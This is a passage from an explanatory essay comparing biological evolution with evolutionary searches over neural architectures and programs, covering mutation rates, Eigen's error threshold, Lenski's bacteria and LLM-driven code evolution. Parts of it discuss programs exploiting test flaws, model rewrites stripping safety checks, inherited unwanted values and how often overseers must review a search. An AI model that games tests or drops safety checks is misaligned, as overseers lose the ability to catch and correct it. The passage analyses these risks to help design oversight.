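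A harsher test compares search methods with random sampling, which involves no selection. *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) distinguishes random sampling, which takes a single architecture without comparing it with others, from random search, which tries many and keeps the best. *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (2019) reports that more than 200 architectures sampled from one popular space all scored within one percentage point of each other on CIFAR-10 after full training. Most published search methods did about as well as the average architecture in their space, and most recent gains in accuracy had come from manual improvements to training.

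People had evidently done much of the selecting before the search began, by leaving most bad architectures out of the search space. The search strategy still matters, since evolution beat random search in Real and colleagues' experiments, but the algorithm accounts for only part of the result's quality.

### Searches since 2025

Most language models rely on attention, in which the model compares each piece of text with all the earlier pieces, so computation grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention condenses the earlier text into a memory of fixed size. Computation then grows only in proportion to the length, but details may be lost. Several recent searches were for better forms of linear attention or good mixtures of linear and standard attention.

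Gu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Jet-Nemotron*, searched for a mixture at the chip company NVIDIA. Instead of training new networks, they started from a finished language model, Qwen2.5, and froze the weights of the layers between its attention layers. Every candidate thus inherited much of what an existing model had learned, unlike the children in ageing evolution. The search had four steps:

1. Build a network with both kinds of attention in each layer, train it with shared weights, and find which layers most need full attention.
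2. Compare six existing designs for linear attention and keep the best.
3. Improve that design by hand.
4. Try combinations of sizes while keeping the memory that the model needs for earlier text constant.

The most important layers varied by test. Only two were critical for MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge exam, while two or three, not necessarily the same ones, mattered most for finding information in a text. The researchers therefore had to decide which abilities counted. Their smaller model scored 60.8 on MMLU, against 60.3 for the comparable Qwen3 model, and generated long texts about 47 times as fast.

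Language models can also run the search. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called ASI-Arch that keeps a pool of the 50 best designs. A language model receives one parent from the top ten and four other designs as examples, then writes the code for a new design. Other language models fix errors and analyse the results. The system started from a linear-attention design called DeltaNet and tested 1,773 small networks. The project took about 20,000 GPU-hours.

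Of the small networks, 1,350 beat DeltaNet. The researchers tested about 150 of them at a larger size and counted 105 as state of the art. The best of five even larger models averaged 0.97 points above DeltaNet, while Mamba2, the strongest human design in the comparison, averaged 0.34 above it. The five models' average gain over DeltaNet was 0.77 points on tests used during the search but only 0.29 on new tests.

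Gains this small depend on the experimental set-up. In the same comparison, Gated DeltaNet, a refinement of DeltaNet, scored 0.58 points below the original, but Gu and colleagues found it better on all four of their groups of tests.

ASI-Arch's score is also unusual, because a language model supplies a third of it:

$$\text{Fitness} = \tfrac{1}{3}\left[\sigma(\Delta_{\text{loss}}) + \sigma(\Delta_{\text{benchmark}}) + \text{judge}\right]$$

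The first two terms measure improvement over DeltaNet in prediction error and in test results. The function $\sigma$ converts each improvement to a value between 0 and 1, with no improvement presumably giving 0.5. The judge, a language model, grades qualities such as novelty and elegance, also from 0 to 1, and DeltaNet's grade is 4/9. A top grade therefore adds more to a design's fitness than any reduction in prediction error could. The judge's influence also grows late in the search, when further gains barely change the other terms. Xu and colleagues intended this, to stop any one measurement from dominating.

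The paper first appeared as *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, named after the Go program that beat the world's best players, and drew criticism for its tone. A post on the forum LessWrong, *asi arch does this hold up*, accepts that the engineering is real but objects that nobody had shown the judge's grades to be consistent, so a persuasive description might earn a higher score. It also criticizes the original paper for presenting a straight line on one graph of discoveries against computing time as a law of scientific discovery. The post carries little authority, but the formula supports its objection about the judge. The current version of the paper has a more modest title and adds two shorter repeat runs. These agreed closely with each other, which makes a fluke less likely but does not show whether the judge measures anything useful.

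In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (October 2026), Liu, An and colleagues organised a search as a research team. Sixteen copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each received a profile from a different field, such as signal filtering or dynamical systems. A formula selected which copy made the next proposal, favouring those whose earlier designs had improved on the best model so far while giving less-tried copies a chance. Selection therefore acted on the copies as well as on their designs.

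In 80 rounds the team tested 63 designs. The best scored 1.04 on a scale where the starting design, Gated DeltaNet-2, scores 0. A team without the profiles reached 0.54 and stopped improving after round 22. At a larger size the winning design beat Gated DeltaNet-2 in every category, though only narrowly on artificial retrieval tasks (67.3% to 66.9%).

### Choices made before the search starts

Xu and colleagues say that ASI-Arch removes the fixed search space of older methods. A language model can write code that no one listed in advance, but people still decided a great deal before the search began, as they did in the other searches.

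| | Real and colleagues | Gu and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting material | Random networks | A trained Qwen2.5 model | DeltaNet and notes on about 100 papers | Gated DeltaNet-2 and 16 profiles |
| Open to change | Connections and eight operations in two cells | Attention layers | Code for the attention layer | How the memory stores, updates and retrieves |
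| Score | Accuracy on pictures | Accuracy on chosen tests, and speed | Prediction error, tests and a judge | Prediction error, common sense and retrieval |
| Reasons to reject | Loops in the network | Slow training | Training over twice as slow, or suspiciously low error | Training at least 1.2 times as slow |

Designers also choose the model's instructions. The prompt in *EvoTreeNAD* (2026), another architecture search run by a language model, includes instructions to produce several clearly distinct designs that meet all constraints, along with suggested directions for improving earlier designs.

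Existing human work also shapes the proposals. Xu and colleagues had a language model trace the ideas behind ASI-Arch's designs. It attributed 51.7% of them to the notes on published papers and 10.1% to original invention, a share that fell to 6.6% among the 105 best designs. These labels are rough because a language model assigned them, but they suggest that the system mostly recombined and refined published work.

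People may not need to prepare such notes themselves. In a later test of 120 designs, people still chose the topic and the score, but GPT-5.5 compiled the notes. The search did about as well as with notes compiled by people.

Evidence from mathematics suggests that these early choices can matter more than the search algorithm. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve, an evolutionary system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two simple methods on nine problems at a cost of $20 per problem. The first method samples many independent programs from a language model and keeps the best, and it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The second prompts the model with a random selection of earlier programs that ran without errors, regardless of their scores, and it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six.

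On one problem, where lower numbers are better, all the methods improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers then rewrote the problem by hand so that the search covered a larger class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482. Changing the search space improved the bound about twenty times as much as the original search had. Expert hints also helped. On a problem about packing circles into a square, ShinkaEvolve found the best known result in all three runs with hints and in one of three without them.

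*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) disputes part of this, reporting that the simple methods did worse than both AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on the three problems it tested. Its own method did as well at circle packing without the specialist prompt and starting program as with them, but did worse without them on a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. How much a search depends on human preparation seems to vary with the problem and the method.

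The choice of score clearly affected the search by Liu and colleagues. They ran it a second time with the same profiles, rules and budget, but scored designs only on how well they predicted text. The new winner was much better than the first at predicting the last words of passages from novels, with a perplexity of 46.4 instead of 52.3. It was worse at predicting Wikipedia text and less accurate on common-sense questions (42.3% instead of 43.3%) and retrieval (26.7% instead of 29.8%). They ran only one search per score, so chance may explain part of the difference.

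## Copying errors and deliberate changes as sources of variation

Selection needs variants to act on. In organisms, new variants come largely from mistakes that cells make when they copy or repair DNA. Computers almost never make mistakes when they copy files, so a programmer who wants variants has to add a step that changes the copies.

### How cells copy DNA

A strand of DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, the bases A, C, G and T. It is paired with a matching strand, with A opposite T and C opposite G. Before a cell divides, the strands separate, and enzymes called DNA polymerases build a new partner for each, one base at a time.

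The chemical bonds between opposite bases favour the right partner only weakly. *Fidelity in Archaeal Information Processing* puts the error rate they could achieve alone at about one in a hundred. Cells do far better than that, in three stages:

1. Shape. A correct pair of bases fits the pocket of the enzyme where the bases join, and a wrong pair usually doesn't. Bębenek and Ziuzia-Graczyk (2018), in *Fidelity of DNA replication*, estimate that polymerases insert a wrong base once in every 10,000 to 100,000.
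2. Proofreading. A wrong base slows the enzyme down. The end of the new strand then moves to a second site on the enzyme, which cuts off the last base so that copying can resume. This reduces errors by a factor of 100 to 1,000.
3. Mismatch repair. Other proteins find most of the remaining mismatches and replace the faulty piece of the new strand. Lujan and Kunkel (2021), in *Stability across the Whole Nuclear Genome*, compared organisms with and without working repair and found that it reduces mutations by a factor of 50 to 130.

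Multiplying the three gives between one error per 50 million bases and one per 13 billion, which fits Bębenek and Ziuzia-Graczyk's overall estimate of one per 100 million to 10 billion.

Mutations come from copying errors and also from damaged DNA that cells repair badly. Lujan and Kunkel note that in one yeast gene, 40 to 85% of mutations come from a specialised polymerase that doesn't proofread. Geneticists still disagree about what share of human mutations are copying errors.

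### Rates per division and per generation

When comparing AI systems with organisms, Boudry and Friederich cite a review from 2000 that puts the mutation rate in cells with a nucleus at generally no more than $10^{-10}$ per base pair per generation. Whether this is right depends on what "generation" means. For yeast, a generation is one cell division, but a human egg or sperm cell comes from a long series of divisions, and mutations accumulate through all of them.

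Lujan and Kunkel (a co-author of the 2000 review) collected 123 measurements from 48 species. Some of their averages are below, in new mutations per billion base pairs. The quoted rate is 0.1 in these units.

| | Per cell division | Per generation |
|---|---|---|
| Baker's yeast (with paired chromosomes) | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Fruit fly | 0.13 | 5.1 |
| House mouse | 0.11 | 5.1 |
| Human | 0.17 | 12 |

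The quoted rate is therefore roughly right for one round of copying, although most species whose rate per division is known have a somewhat higher one. It is about 120 times too low for a human generation.

To measure these rates, researchers have to stop selection from removing harmful mutations before they can be counted. *Whole Genome Sequencing of Mutation Accumulation Lines Reveals a Low Mutation Rate* describes an experiment in which researchers kept 90 separate lines of a social amoeba for 140 days. Every second day, they reduced each line to a single cell by picking a colony at random, so nearly every mutation that didn't kill its cell had the same chance of lasting. After about 1,000 generations, they sequenced the DNA and found a rate of only $2.9 \times 10^{-11}$ per site per division.

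Geneticists identify new mutations in humans by comparing children's DNA with their parents'. Noyes, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Long-read sequencing of families reveals increased germline and postzygotic mutation rates*, found an average of 95 new mutations per child in 73 children. The rate for changes to a single base was $1.30 \times 10^{-8}$ per base pair per generation. About four in five of these changes came from the father, and each extra year of the father's age added about 1.3. Porubsky, Dashnow and colleagues (2025), in *Human de novo mutation rates from a four-generation pedigree reference*, found a similar single-base rate, $1.17 \times 10^{-8}$, but 98 to 206 new mutations per child. Their total is higher mainly because they also counted changes in stretches of repeated short sequences, which mutate easily.

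### What "random" means

Biologists often describe mutation as random with respect to fitness, meaning that a mutation doesn't become more likely because it would help the organism. Some mutations are still more likely than others. Porubsky and colleagues found single-base changes up to 2.8 times as common as average in centromeres, the regions that hold the two copies of a chromosome together.

When a virus attacks a bacterial culture, the liquid clears within hours as the cells die, but it often turns cloudy again later because a resistant variant has grown (Luria and Delbruck, *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance*, 1943). In 1943, it was an open question whether contact with the virus had made a few cells resistant or a few cells had mutated before the virus arrived.

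To find out, the two researchers grew many separate cultures from a few cells each, spread each culture on a plate with the virus and counted the surviving colonies. If contact with the virus causes resistance, every cell has the same small chance of surviving, and cultures of the same size should give similar counts. The variance of the counts, a measure of their spread, should roughly equal their average. If mutations happen during growth, the number of resistant cells depends on when they happen. A cell that mutates just before the end leaves one or two resistant descendants, while one that mutates ten doublings earlier leaves about a thousand. Most cultures should then have few or no resistant cells, and an occasional one should have very many.

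In one series of twenty cultures, eleven had no resistant colonies. The others had 1, 1, 3, 5, 5, 6, 35, 64 and 107. The variance was around 700, far larger than the average of about 11, so the mutations must have arisen before exposure. The cultures without colonies also give an estimate of the mutation rate. If cultures have $m$ mutations on average, a share $e^{-m}$ will have none. Eleven out of twenty gives $m \approx 0.6$, and dividing this by the number of cells in a culture gives the rate per cell.

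Howard Newcombe confirmed the result in 1949 with a simpler test. He let bacteria grow on plates, smeared the colonies on some plates, and then added the virus. Smearing scatters the descendants of any cell that is already resistant, so each can start its own colony. The smeared plates had up to 50 times as many resistant colonies as the others. If the virus had caused the resistance, smearing would have made little difference.

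There are exceptions in nature. Greenspan and Kukan (2024), in *Historical Highlight*, point out that Luria and Delbrück's results might have been harder to interpret with another strain, given what biologists have since learned about bacterial defences. Some bacteria insert pieces of an attacking virus's DNA into their own genome, use them to recognise the virus next time, and pass them on to their descendants. John Cairns and colleagues reported in 1988 that starving bacteria seemed to gain useful mutations more often than useless ones. Other biologists have explained much of this by extra copies of a weak gene or by a general rise in mutation under stress, neither of which requires the cell to pick out the mutation that would help.

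### Eigen's error threshold

Mutation produces the variants that selection acts on, but above a certain rate it destroys the adaptations selection has built up. The chemist Manfred Eigen worked out that rate in 1971.

Suppose that the best sequence in a population has $L$ sites and that each site has a probability $u$ of changing when the sequence is copied. The chance of a perfect copy is $Q = (1-u)^L$, or approximately $e^{-uL}$. Suppose also that the best sequence leaves $\sigma$ times as many copies as any other. If it makes up a share $x$ of the population, and mutations almost never restore it once it has changed, its share in the next generation is

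$$x' = \frac{\sigma Q x}{\sigma x + (1 - x)}$$

The share stops changing when $x' = x$, which happens at

$$x = \frac{\sigma Q - 1}{\sigma - 1}$$

This is positive only if $\sigma Q > 1$. Taking logarithms gives the longest sequence that selection can maintain:

$$L_{\max} \approx \frac{\ln \sigma}{u}$$

With $\sigma = 10$ and $u = 0.01$, the limit is about 230 sites. The best sequence would make up 30% of the population if it had 100 sites, and 4% if it had 200. With 250 sites, it would disappear even though it reproduces ten times as fast as its rivals, because only 8% of its copies would be perfect, which is 0.8 perfect copies for every copy that a rival leaves.

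Copying accuracy affects this limit more than the strength of selection does. Raising $\sigma$ from 10 to 100 doubles the limit to 460 sites, while making errors ten times rarer raises it to 2,300. Without enzymes, the bonds between bases would keep the error rate down to only about 0.01. This suggests that the first self-copying molecules could have been at most a few hundred bases long. That seems too short to encode accurate copying enzymes, a problem biologists call Eigen's paradox.

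Modern microbes are far below the threshold, which is 2.3 mutations per copy for $\sigma = 10$. *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* gives 0.0008 mutations per generation for the gut bacterium *E. coli* and 0.0017 for baker's yeast, counting only the sites where a change would affect fitness. The human genome has about 3 billion sites, while the formula allows only 180 million at the human rate of $1.3 \times 10^{-8}$ mutations per site. But the formula assumes that every change is harmful and that nothing recombines, whereas most changes to human DNA have little or no effect on fitness, and people reproduce sexually.

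### Exact copies in software

Software has an error threshold only if a programmer builds one in. Boudry and Friederich mention that electrical noise and cosmic rays sometimes flip a bit, but computers store and send data with extra bits that reveal such errors, so they can correct the data or fetch it again. A designer who has tested one copy of a program can therefore be practically certain that a million other copies contain the same text, whereas a breeder cannot be certain that a million hens have the same genome. Exact copying also means that any fault the tests missed is in every copy of the program.

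A population of programs would never contain anything new without a variation operator. In a genetic algorithm with strings of 100 bits and a 1% chance of flipping each bit, about 37% of copies are unchanged ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.366$). Another 37% have one flipped bit, 18% have two and 8% have three or more.

Eigen's error threshold also applies to evolutionary algorithms. If the best string is copied ten times as often as the rest, a 1% chance of flipping each bit will eliminate it once the strings are longer than about 230 bits. A programmer can prevent this by setting a lower rate. Elitism, which carries the best candidate into the next generation unchanged, removes the threshold.

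Boudry and Friederich ask whether variation among AI systems will come from copying errors or from designers' deliberate changes. So far almost all of it has come from deliberate changes, but these can have effects that nobody chose. For example, someone who rounds a language model's weights to fewer digits so that it can run on a laptop doesn't choose which of its answers will change as a result.

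### Mutation rates that evolve

Evolution strategies, introduced earlier, can let each candidate inherit the size of its own mutations. In a common version, a parent has a list of numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and a step size $s$. The computer changes the step size first and then uses the new value to change the numbers:

$$s' = s\, e^{\tau z_0}, \qquad x_i' = x_i + s' z_i$$

Each $z$ is a new random number, usually between -1 and 1, and $\tau$ sets how quickly step sizes can change. With $\tau = 0.3$, most children have a step size between 0.74 and 1.35 times their parent's. The fitness function does not use $s$, but good step sizes spread because they tend to produce good numbers, which the children inherit together with the step size.

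Mutation rates in organisms evolve too, through gene variants that make copying or repair less accurate. Selection against these variants is weak in sexual species. According to *The Evolutionary Interplay of Somatic and Germline Mutation Rates*, most of the harmful mutations such a variant causes are on other chromosomes, and recombination soon separates them from the variant. Under the drift-barrier hypothesis, selection lowers the mutation rate until the benefit of any further reduction is too small to outweigh chance. *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* disputes this because the rate in baker's yeast is over 3,000 times the estimated barrier. Accurate copying also has drawbacks for the cell, which may keep the rate from falling further.

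### Inherited training and merged models

The genes an animal passes to its offspring do not contain what it learned. A dog that has learned to herd sheep may have puppies that learn quickly, but each puppy has to be taught. The French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck believed parents pass on characteristics they acquire during their lives. Such inheritance is rare in animals but easy in software, where a new model can start with a copy of its parent's trained weights.

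In 2017, DeepMind described one such method, population-based training, in which many networks train in parallel. Periodically, the computer replaces a poorly performing network's weights with those of a better one, slightly changes the settings that control its training, and resumes training. Reusing trained weights saves a lot of computation, as it did for Jet-Nemotron, which began from a finished language model.

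Inheriting weights also changes what selection can act on. In ageing evolution, a child inherits only an architecture and trains from scratch, so its dispositions come mostly from its own training. A child that inherits weights starts with its parent's dispositions, including those that no test measured. If the shield-collecting agent from the first section had become a parent, its copies would have collected shields from their first step. When weights are inherited, learned values therefore meet Lewontin's condition of heritability. Designers can select for the values they want in such a population, but unwanted values can also spread through it.

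Developers can also combine the weights of several trained models. Suppose two developers start from the same model with weights $\theta_0$. One trains it on mathematics and gets $\theta_1$, and the other trains it on Japanese and gets $\theta_2$. A simple merge adds up the changes:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + \lambda_1(\theta_1 - \theta_0) + \lambda_2(\theta_2 - \theta_0)$$

If a weight was 0.50 in the original model, 0.58 after training on mathematics and 0.46 after training on Japanese, then setting both $\lambda$s to 1 gives 0.54. In 2024 the Tokyo company Sakana AI used an evolutionary algorithm to search for good ways to merge models. A merger of a Japanese language model with models trained for mathematics solved more mathematics problems in Japanese than any of the models it was made from.

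Merging differs from recombination in animals, where a child gets each copy of a gene from one parent or the other. A merge can blend any number of parents. With a negative $\lambda$ it can also subtract a change, and researchers have used this to make models produce less toxic language. Merging usually works only among models with a recent common ancestor, because otherwise weights in the same position may do unrelated things. Testing the parents is not enough to show that a merged model is safe, because weights work in combination and the merged model contains combinations that none of the parents had.

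### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

A random change to a computer program usually breaks it. A language model trained on a lot of code can generate changes that at least make sense. Since 2023, several research groups have used such models as variation operators.

Google DeepMind's FunSearch, published in *Nature* in January 2024, was the first of these systems to become widely known. The user wrote most of a program and left one short function for the system to improve. FunSearch showed a language model a few earlier versions of the function, sorted by score, and the model wrote a new one. The system then ran the program with the new version and, if it worked, stored that version with its score. FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets, which are collections of points, no three on a line, in a grid with three positions along each dimension. In eight dimensions, the largest known cap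 set had 496 points until FunSearch wrote a program that builds one with 512.

FunSearch needed around a million proposals from the model for a problem of this kind. AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in 2025, needs only thousands, according to the company. It uses stronger models, gives them more information about the problem, and can change whole files of code instead of one function. It runs the loop outlined in the first section. Besides the evaluator, the user supplies a plain-language description of the problem and a starting program, which is typically a naive solution, according to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026). For each proposal, the system combines earlier programs with instructions from a pool of prompts. Only correct programs with high scores go into its database.

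A search that kept only the highest scorers might soon be left with only slight variations on one idea. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes two ways to prevent this. The island method evolves several populations separately for a while. MAP-Elites groups programs by features such as length and complexity and keeps the best program in each group, so a short program can survive even when all the top scorers are long.

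AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a standard method from 1969 needs. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) also lists uses in circuit design, code for AI chips and the scheduling of work in data centres. According to DeepMind's own figures, the new scheduling rule, which is in daily use, recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity.

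Other groups soon wrote open versions, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. Sakana AI reported that its ShinkaEvolve system found a record arrangement of 26 circles in a square after only 150 samples. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes another open system, which uses islands and did at least as well as AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. CodeEvolve also beat both OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems, which is a more informative comparison because all three ran with the same settings and budget. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an AI agent that writes programs edits its own code in a similar loop.

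### Who directs the changes

In an ordinary genetic algorithm, a designer who wants readable programs has to measure readability or accept whatever evolves. A designer using AlphaEvolve can ask for readable programs in the problem description. Designers can therefore influence the variants directly, including in ways that the fitness function does not measure.

But designers often don't know exactly what to ask for. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, the experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and the ways of rewarding progress that led to valid solutions.

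The language model also has tendencies that the person running the search usually didn't give it. It learned which methods are common from existing code and text, and its developer has usually trained it further to behave in certain ways. ASI-Arch, for instance, mostly reworked published ideas, and on some of Gideoni and colleagues' problems, independent samples from a language model did as well as ShinkaEvolve. In such cases, the model's tendencies explain more of the result than selection does.

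Eigen's condition can show when such habits will defeat the test. Suppose that programs with a certain trait leave $w$ times as many copies as programs without it. Each time the model rewrites a program that has the trait, it removes the trait with probability $m$, and it never adds the trait to a program that lacks it. If rewritten programs replace their parents, the trait lasts only if

$$w(1-m) > 1$$

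With $w = 1.5$, the trait disappears if the model removes it in more than a third of rewrites, even though the test favours it throughout. If the trait has no effect on test results, then $w = 1$, and any bias in the rewrites will eventually determine whether programs keep it. For example, if every program starts with the trait and the model removes it in 5% of rewrites, only 8% of programs will still have it after 50 generations.

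This can help designers or harm them. Suppose the trait is a trick that exploits a flaw in the test. A model that removes the trick often enough will keep it rare, which a random variation operator would be unlikely to do. But if the trait is a safety check that slows the program slightly, a model that tends to remove it will make its loss more likely. Real systems are more complicated than the formula, since a model's tendencies depend on the program it is given, and a database can preserve old programs for a long time. MAP-Elites may not preserve the safety check, because it maintains variety only in the features the designer listed. If the designer listed only program length, for example, the check could vanish from short and long programs alike.

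The designer may not even be able to keep the model's tendencies constant. If the search uses a company's online model, an update can change the variants even if the instructions and the test stay the same. The designer can avoid this by keeping the same copy of a model with published weights, and CodeEvolve can use such models.

A programmer who flips bits at a rate of 1% can calculate in advance the chance of producing any particular child. If a language model makes the changes, the designer has to estimate $m$ by experiment, much as the biologists did with their amoebae. She can take a few hundred programs that contain the safety check, have the model rewrite each one, ignore the scores, and count how many still contain it.

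## How fast selection runs and how often people can look

A fast search can produce thousands of generations in the time it takes a person to check a few hundred programs. But software does not evolve faster than organisms in every sense. People who say it is faster could mean that it has shorter generations, has larger populations, gains more information per generation, or uses fewer resources per evaluation. Bacteria in a flask have far larger populations than most computer searches, and shorter generations than some.

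### Lenski's bacteria

In February 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski started growing *E. coli* in 12 flasks of weak glucose solution. Every day someone in the lab moves 1% of each culture into fresh liquid, and every 75th day someone freezes what remains as a record (Fox and Lenski 2015, *From Here to Eternity*). The transferred cells multiply a hundredfold before the glucose runs out. That takes about 6.6 doublings, so 75 days make about 500 generations. Nobody chooses which cells move to the new flask, so this is natural selection in an environment that people made.

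The experiment is still running. The team moved the bacteria from Texas back to Michigan State University, restarted the count at 82,000 generations on 10 September 2025, and has since frozen samples from generation 82,500 (Long-Term Evolution Experiment, *Return of the coli*, 2025).

The liquid also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't eat when oxygen is present. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* traces the citrate to a 1950 recipe for a procedure in which it made penicillin deadlier. Later labs kept the recipe although they rarely needed the citrate, and Lenski's flasks have about twelve times as many molecules of citrate as of glucose. For 31,000 generations, or nearly 13 years of daily transfers, no population fed on it. Then one lineage gained the ability (Leiby, Harcombe and Marx, 2012, *Multiple long-term, experimentally-evolved populations of Escherichia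 coli acquire dependence upon citrate*). When the experiment reached 80,000 generations, *80,000 Generations* (Barrick Lab, 2024) still listed only one of the 12 populations as able to use citrate.

The delay arose because the ability to use citrate depended on earlier mutations in the same lineage, not because mutations were scarce. The cell densities in *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* imply that each flask ends the day with about 500 million cells. At the mutation rate given earlier for *E. coli*, roughly 400,000 new mutations arise per flask per day at sites that affect fitness. But when Zachary Blount and colleagues restarted that population from frozen samples of different ages, the ability reappeared in only a few of the restarts, all of them from later samples. Even a very useful trait may therefore fail to appear over many generations.

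### Generation times

| | One generation | Generations a week | Time for 82,500 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program with a one-minute test | 1 minute | 10,080 | 57 days |
| Lenski's *E. coli* | 3.6 hours on average | 46 | 34 years |
| Network with a five-hour training run | 5 hours | 34 | 47 years |
| Annual animal | 1 year | 0.02 | 82,500 years |
| Human | 20 years | 0.001 | 1.65 million years |

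The human figure is based on Texas Scientist's *A 75,000–Generation Contrast*, which matches 75,000 generations of the bacteria with 1.5 million years of human ancestry.

The software rows count successive generations, in which a parent needs its score before it can have offspring. More processors let a search test more candidates at once, but they don't make each generation faster. In the week-long ageing-evolution search by Real and colleagues, each network took just under four hours to train, assuming each processor trained one at a time, so no line of descent could have had more than about 44 generations.

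That search had a population of 100. Matching the population of one of Lenski's flasks would mean scoring 500 million programs, which would take 1,000 processors nearly a year at a minute per program. The bacteria in a flask all compete at the same time, in a single day, on a quarter of a milligram of glucose.

### Bits per generation

A bit is the information that settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) uses eye colour as an example. If half the animals in a population have blue eyes and half have brown, a given animal is equally likely to have either colour. If a breeder keeps only the blue-eyed half, and eye colour is heritable, the next generation will all have blue eyes, and selection will have supplied one bit.

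More generally, keeping a fraction $f$ of the candidates supplies at most

$$\log_2 \frac{1}{f} \text{ bits}$$

Keeping the best of 25, as ageing evolution does when choosing a parent, supplies up to 4.6 bits. This amount rises slowly as selection gets harsher, and doubling it to 9.3 bits would require keeping the best of 625. Selection reaches the formula's maximum only if the test makes no mistakes and offspring inherit the trait exactly. In the beetle example, brown beetles rose from 50% to 98% of the population in ten generations, a gain of just under 0.9 bits by Worden's measure, or less than a tenth of a bit per generation.

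In a species where each pair has $N$ offspring, Worden puts the long-term limit at about $\log_2(N/2)$ bits per generation. Sixteen offspring per pair would allow three bits, divided among all the animal's traits. In *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) treat selection as a form of control and measure its information by how far it moves a population from what chance alone would produce. They prove that selection can't specify bodies and behaviour more precisely than it controls the make-up of the population.

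This limits what a designer can specify through selection alone. Specifying fifty independent yes-or-no features takes 50 bits. If each child has one parent and each choice of parent supplies 4.6 bits, selection needs at least 11 generations, even with a perfect test for all fifty features.

### What recombination adds

The physicist David MacKay argued in 1999 that recombination can greatly raise the limit. In his model, a genome has $G$ positions, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles in each generation, and then the less fit half dies. The population gains up to roughly one bit per generation with mutation alone, but on the order of $\sqrt{G}$ bits with recombination.

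When $G = 10{,}000$, random genomes have 5,000 good positions on average, with a typical spread of 50 either way. Removing the worse half of the population raises the average by about 40. Without recombination, the survivors' offspring are near copies of their parents, so the population soon runs out of variation. Recombination mixes the genomes of two parents that differ at thousands of positions, so their children inherit different combinations of good and bad positions. This restores most of the spread, and the next round of selection can again raise the average by dozens of good positions.

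Worden considers the model irrelevant to real organisms because it assumes that the effects of genes add up. Many reactions in a cell form chains in which every enzyme has to work, so fitness behaves more like a product, which is zero if any factor is zero. He also objects that MacKay counted "good" positions in the genome instead of measuring information in the animal's body and behaviour. But Worden concedes that he has not rigorously proved his own limit. In *Precision of adaptation*, the computer scientist Watkins agrees with MacKay's main point that sexual populations can take in information much faster, but adds that they can use this capacity only if the genetic code for a trait is spread out.

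In software, a designer can often tell which description applies. The machine with six switches fits MacKay's model exactly, because each correct switch adds one point. A sorting program is closer to Worden's description, because one wrong line can ruin it and two halves of different working programs may not work together.

### Why gradients learn more from each evaluation

Most neural networks learn by gradient descent, which changes all the weights a little at a time in the direction that reduces the error. If a network has $n$ weights, a small step $\delta$ changes its error $L$ by approximately

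$$\Delta L \approx g \cdot \delta = \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i \delta_i$$

where $g_i$ is the slope of the error with respect to weight $i$. An evolutionary algorithm tries a random $\delta$ and gets one number back, the new score. The usual training method, backpropagation, calculates all $n$ slopes for a few times the work of one evaluation. Finding them by changing one weight at a time would take $n$ extra evaluations.

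In a network with $n$ weights, a small random step typically changes the error by only about $1/\sqrt{n}$ as much as a step of the same length straight downhill, and half of random steps make the error worse. With a million weights, the downhill step is about a thousand times as effective. This is why a single inner-loop training run can change a network more than many generations of random mutation would.

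Gradients require an error that varies smoothly with the weights. A pass-or-fail test of a sorting program has no useful gradient, so searches over program text still rely on selection. Gradients also describe only the error the designer chose to measure, so a flaw in that measure affects the network sooner than it would under selection.

### What a weekly review misses

A breeder of annual animals can look at every generation. Someone who checks the software searches once a week sees one generation in 10,080 when each generation takes a minute, and about one in 34 when each takes five hours.

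The formula for the beetles shows how much can happen in between. A trait with advantage $w$ goes from a share $p_0$ to a share $p_t$ in

$$t = \frac{1}{\ln w} \, \ln\!\left(\frac{p_t/(1-p_t)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}\right)$$

generations. Suppose a trait starts in one individual in a million and gives a 1% advantage. If chance doesn't eliminate it early on, it reaches half the population in about 1,390 generations. That is nearly 1,400 years for annual animals and more than nine months for the five-hour search, but only 23 hours for the one-minute search. By the end of the week, the reviewer of the one-minute search would find the trait in practically every program. She might take it for a normal feature, since she would have nothing to compare it with.

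A designer could decide how often to review the programs based on how fast an unwanted trait might spread. If a tenth of the population has the trait and she reads 30 programs chosen at random, she has a 96% chance of seeing it at least once. A trait that starts in one program in 1,000 with a 1% advantage reaches a tenth of the population after about 470 generations, or eight hours, so she would have to look that often. With a 50% advantage, it takes 12 minutes.

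But looking often doesn't help if nobody tests for the right thing. Lab members have handled Lenski's flasks daily for decades. After 50,000 generations, Leiby and colleagues tested the bacteria's growth and found that three populations that couldn't eat citrate had come to need it to grow their best on glucose, because it helps them take up iron.

### Pausing, replaying and rolling back

A designer can make a search stop every 500 generations until someone approves the next batch, instead of letting it run for a week between reviews. If reviewers work around the clock and each review takes an hour, a search that takes one minute per generation loses about 11% of its time. Reviewing every generation for an hour would cut the search from 10,080 generations a week to 165.

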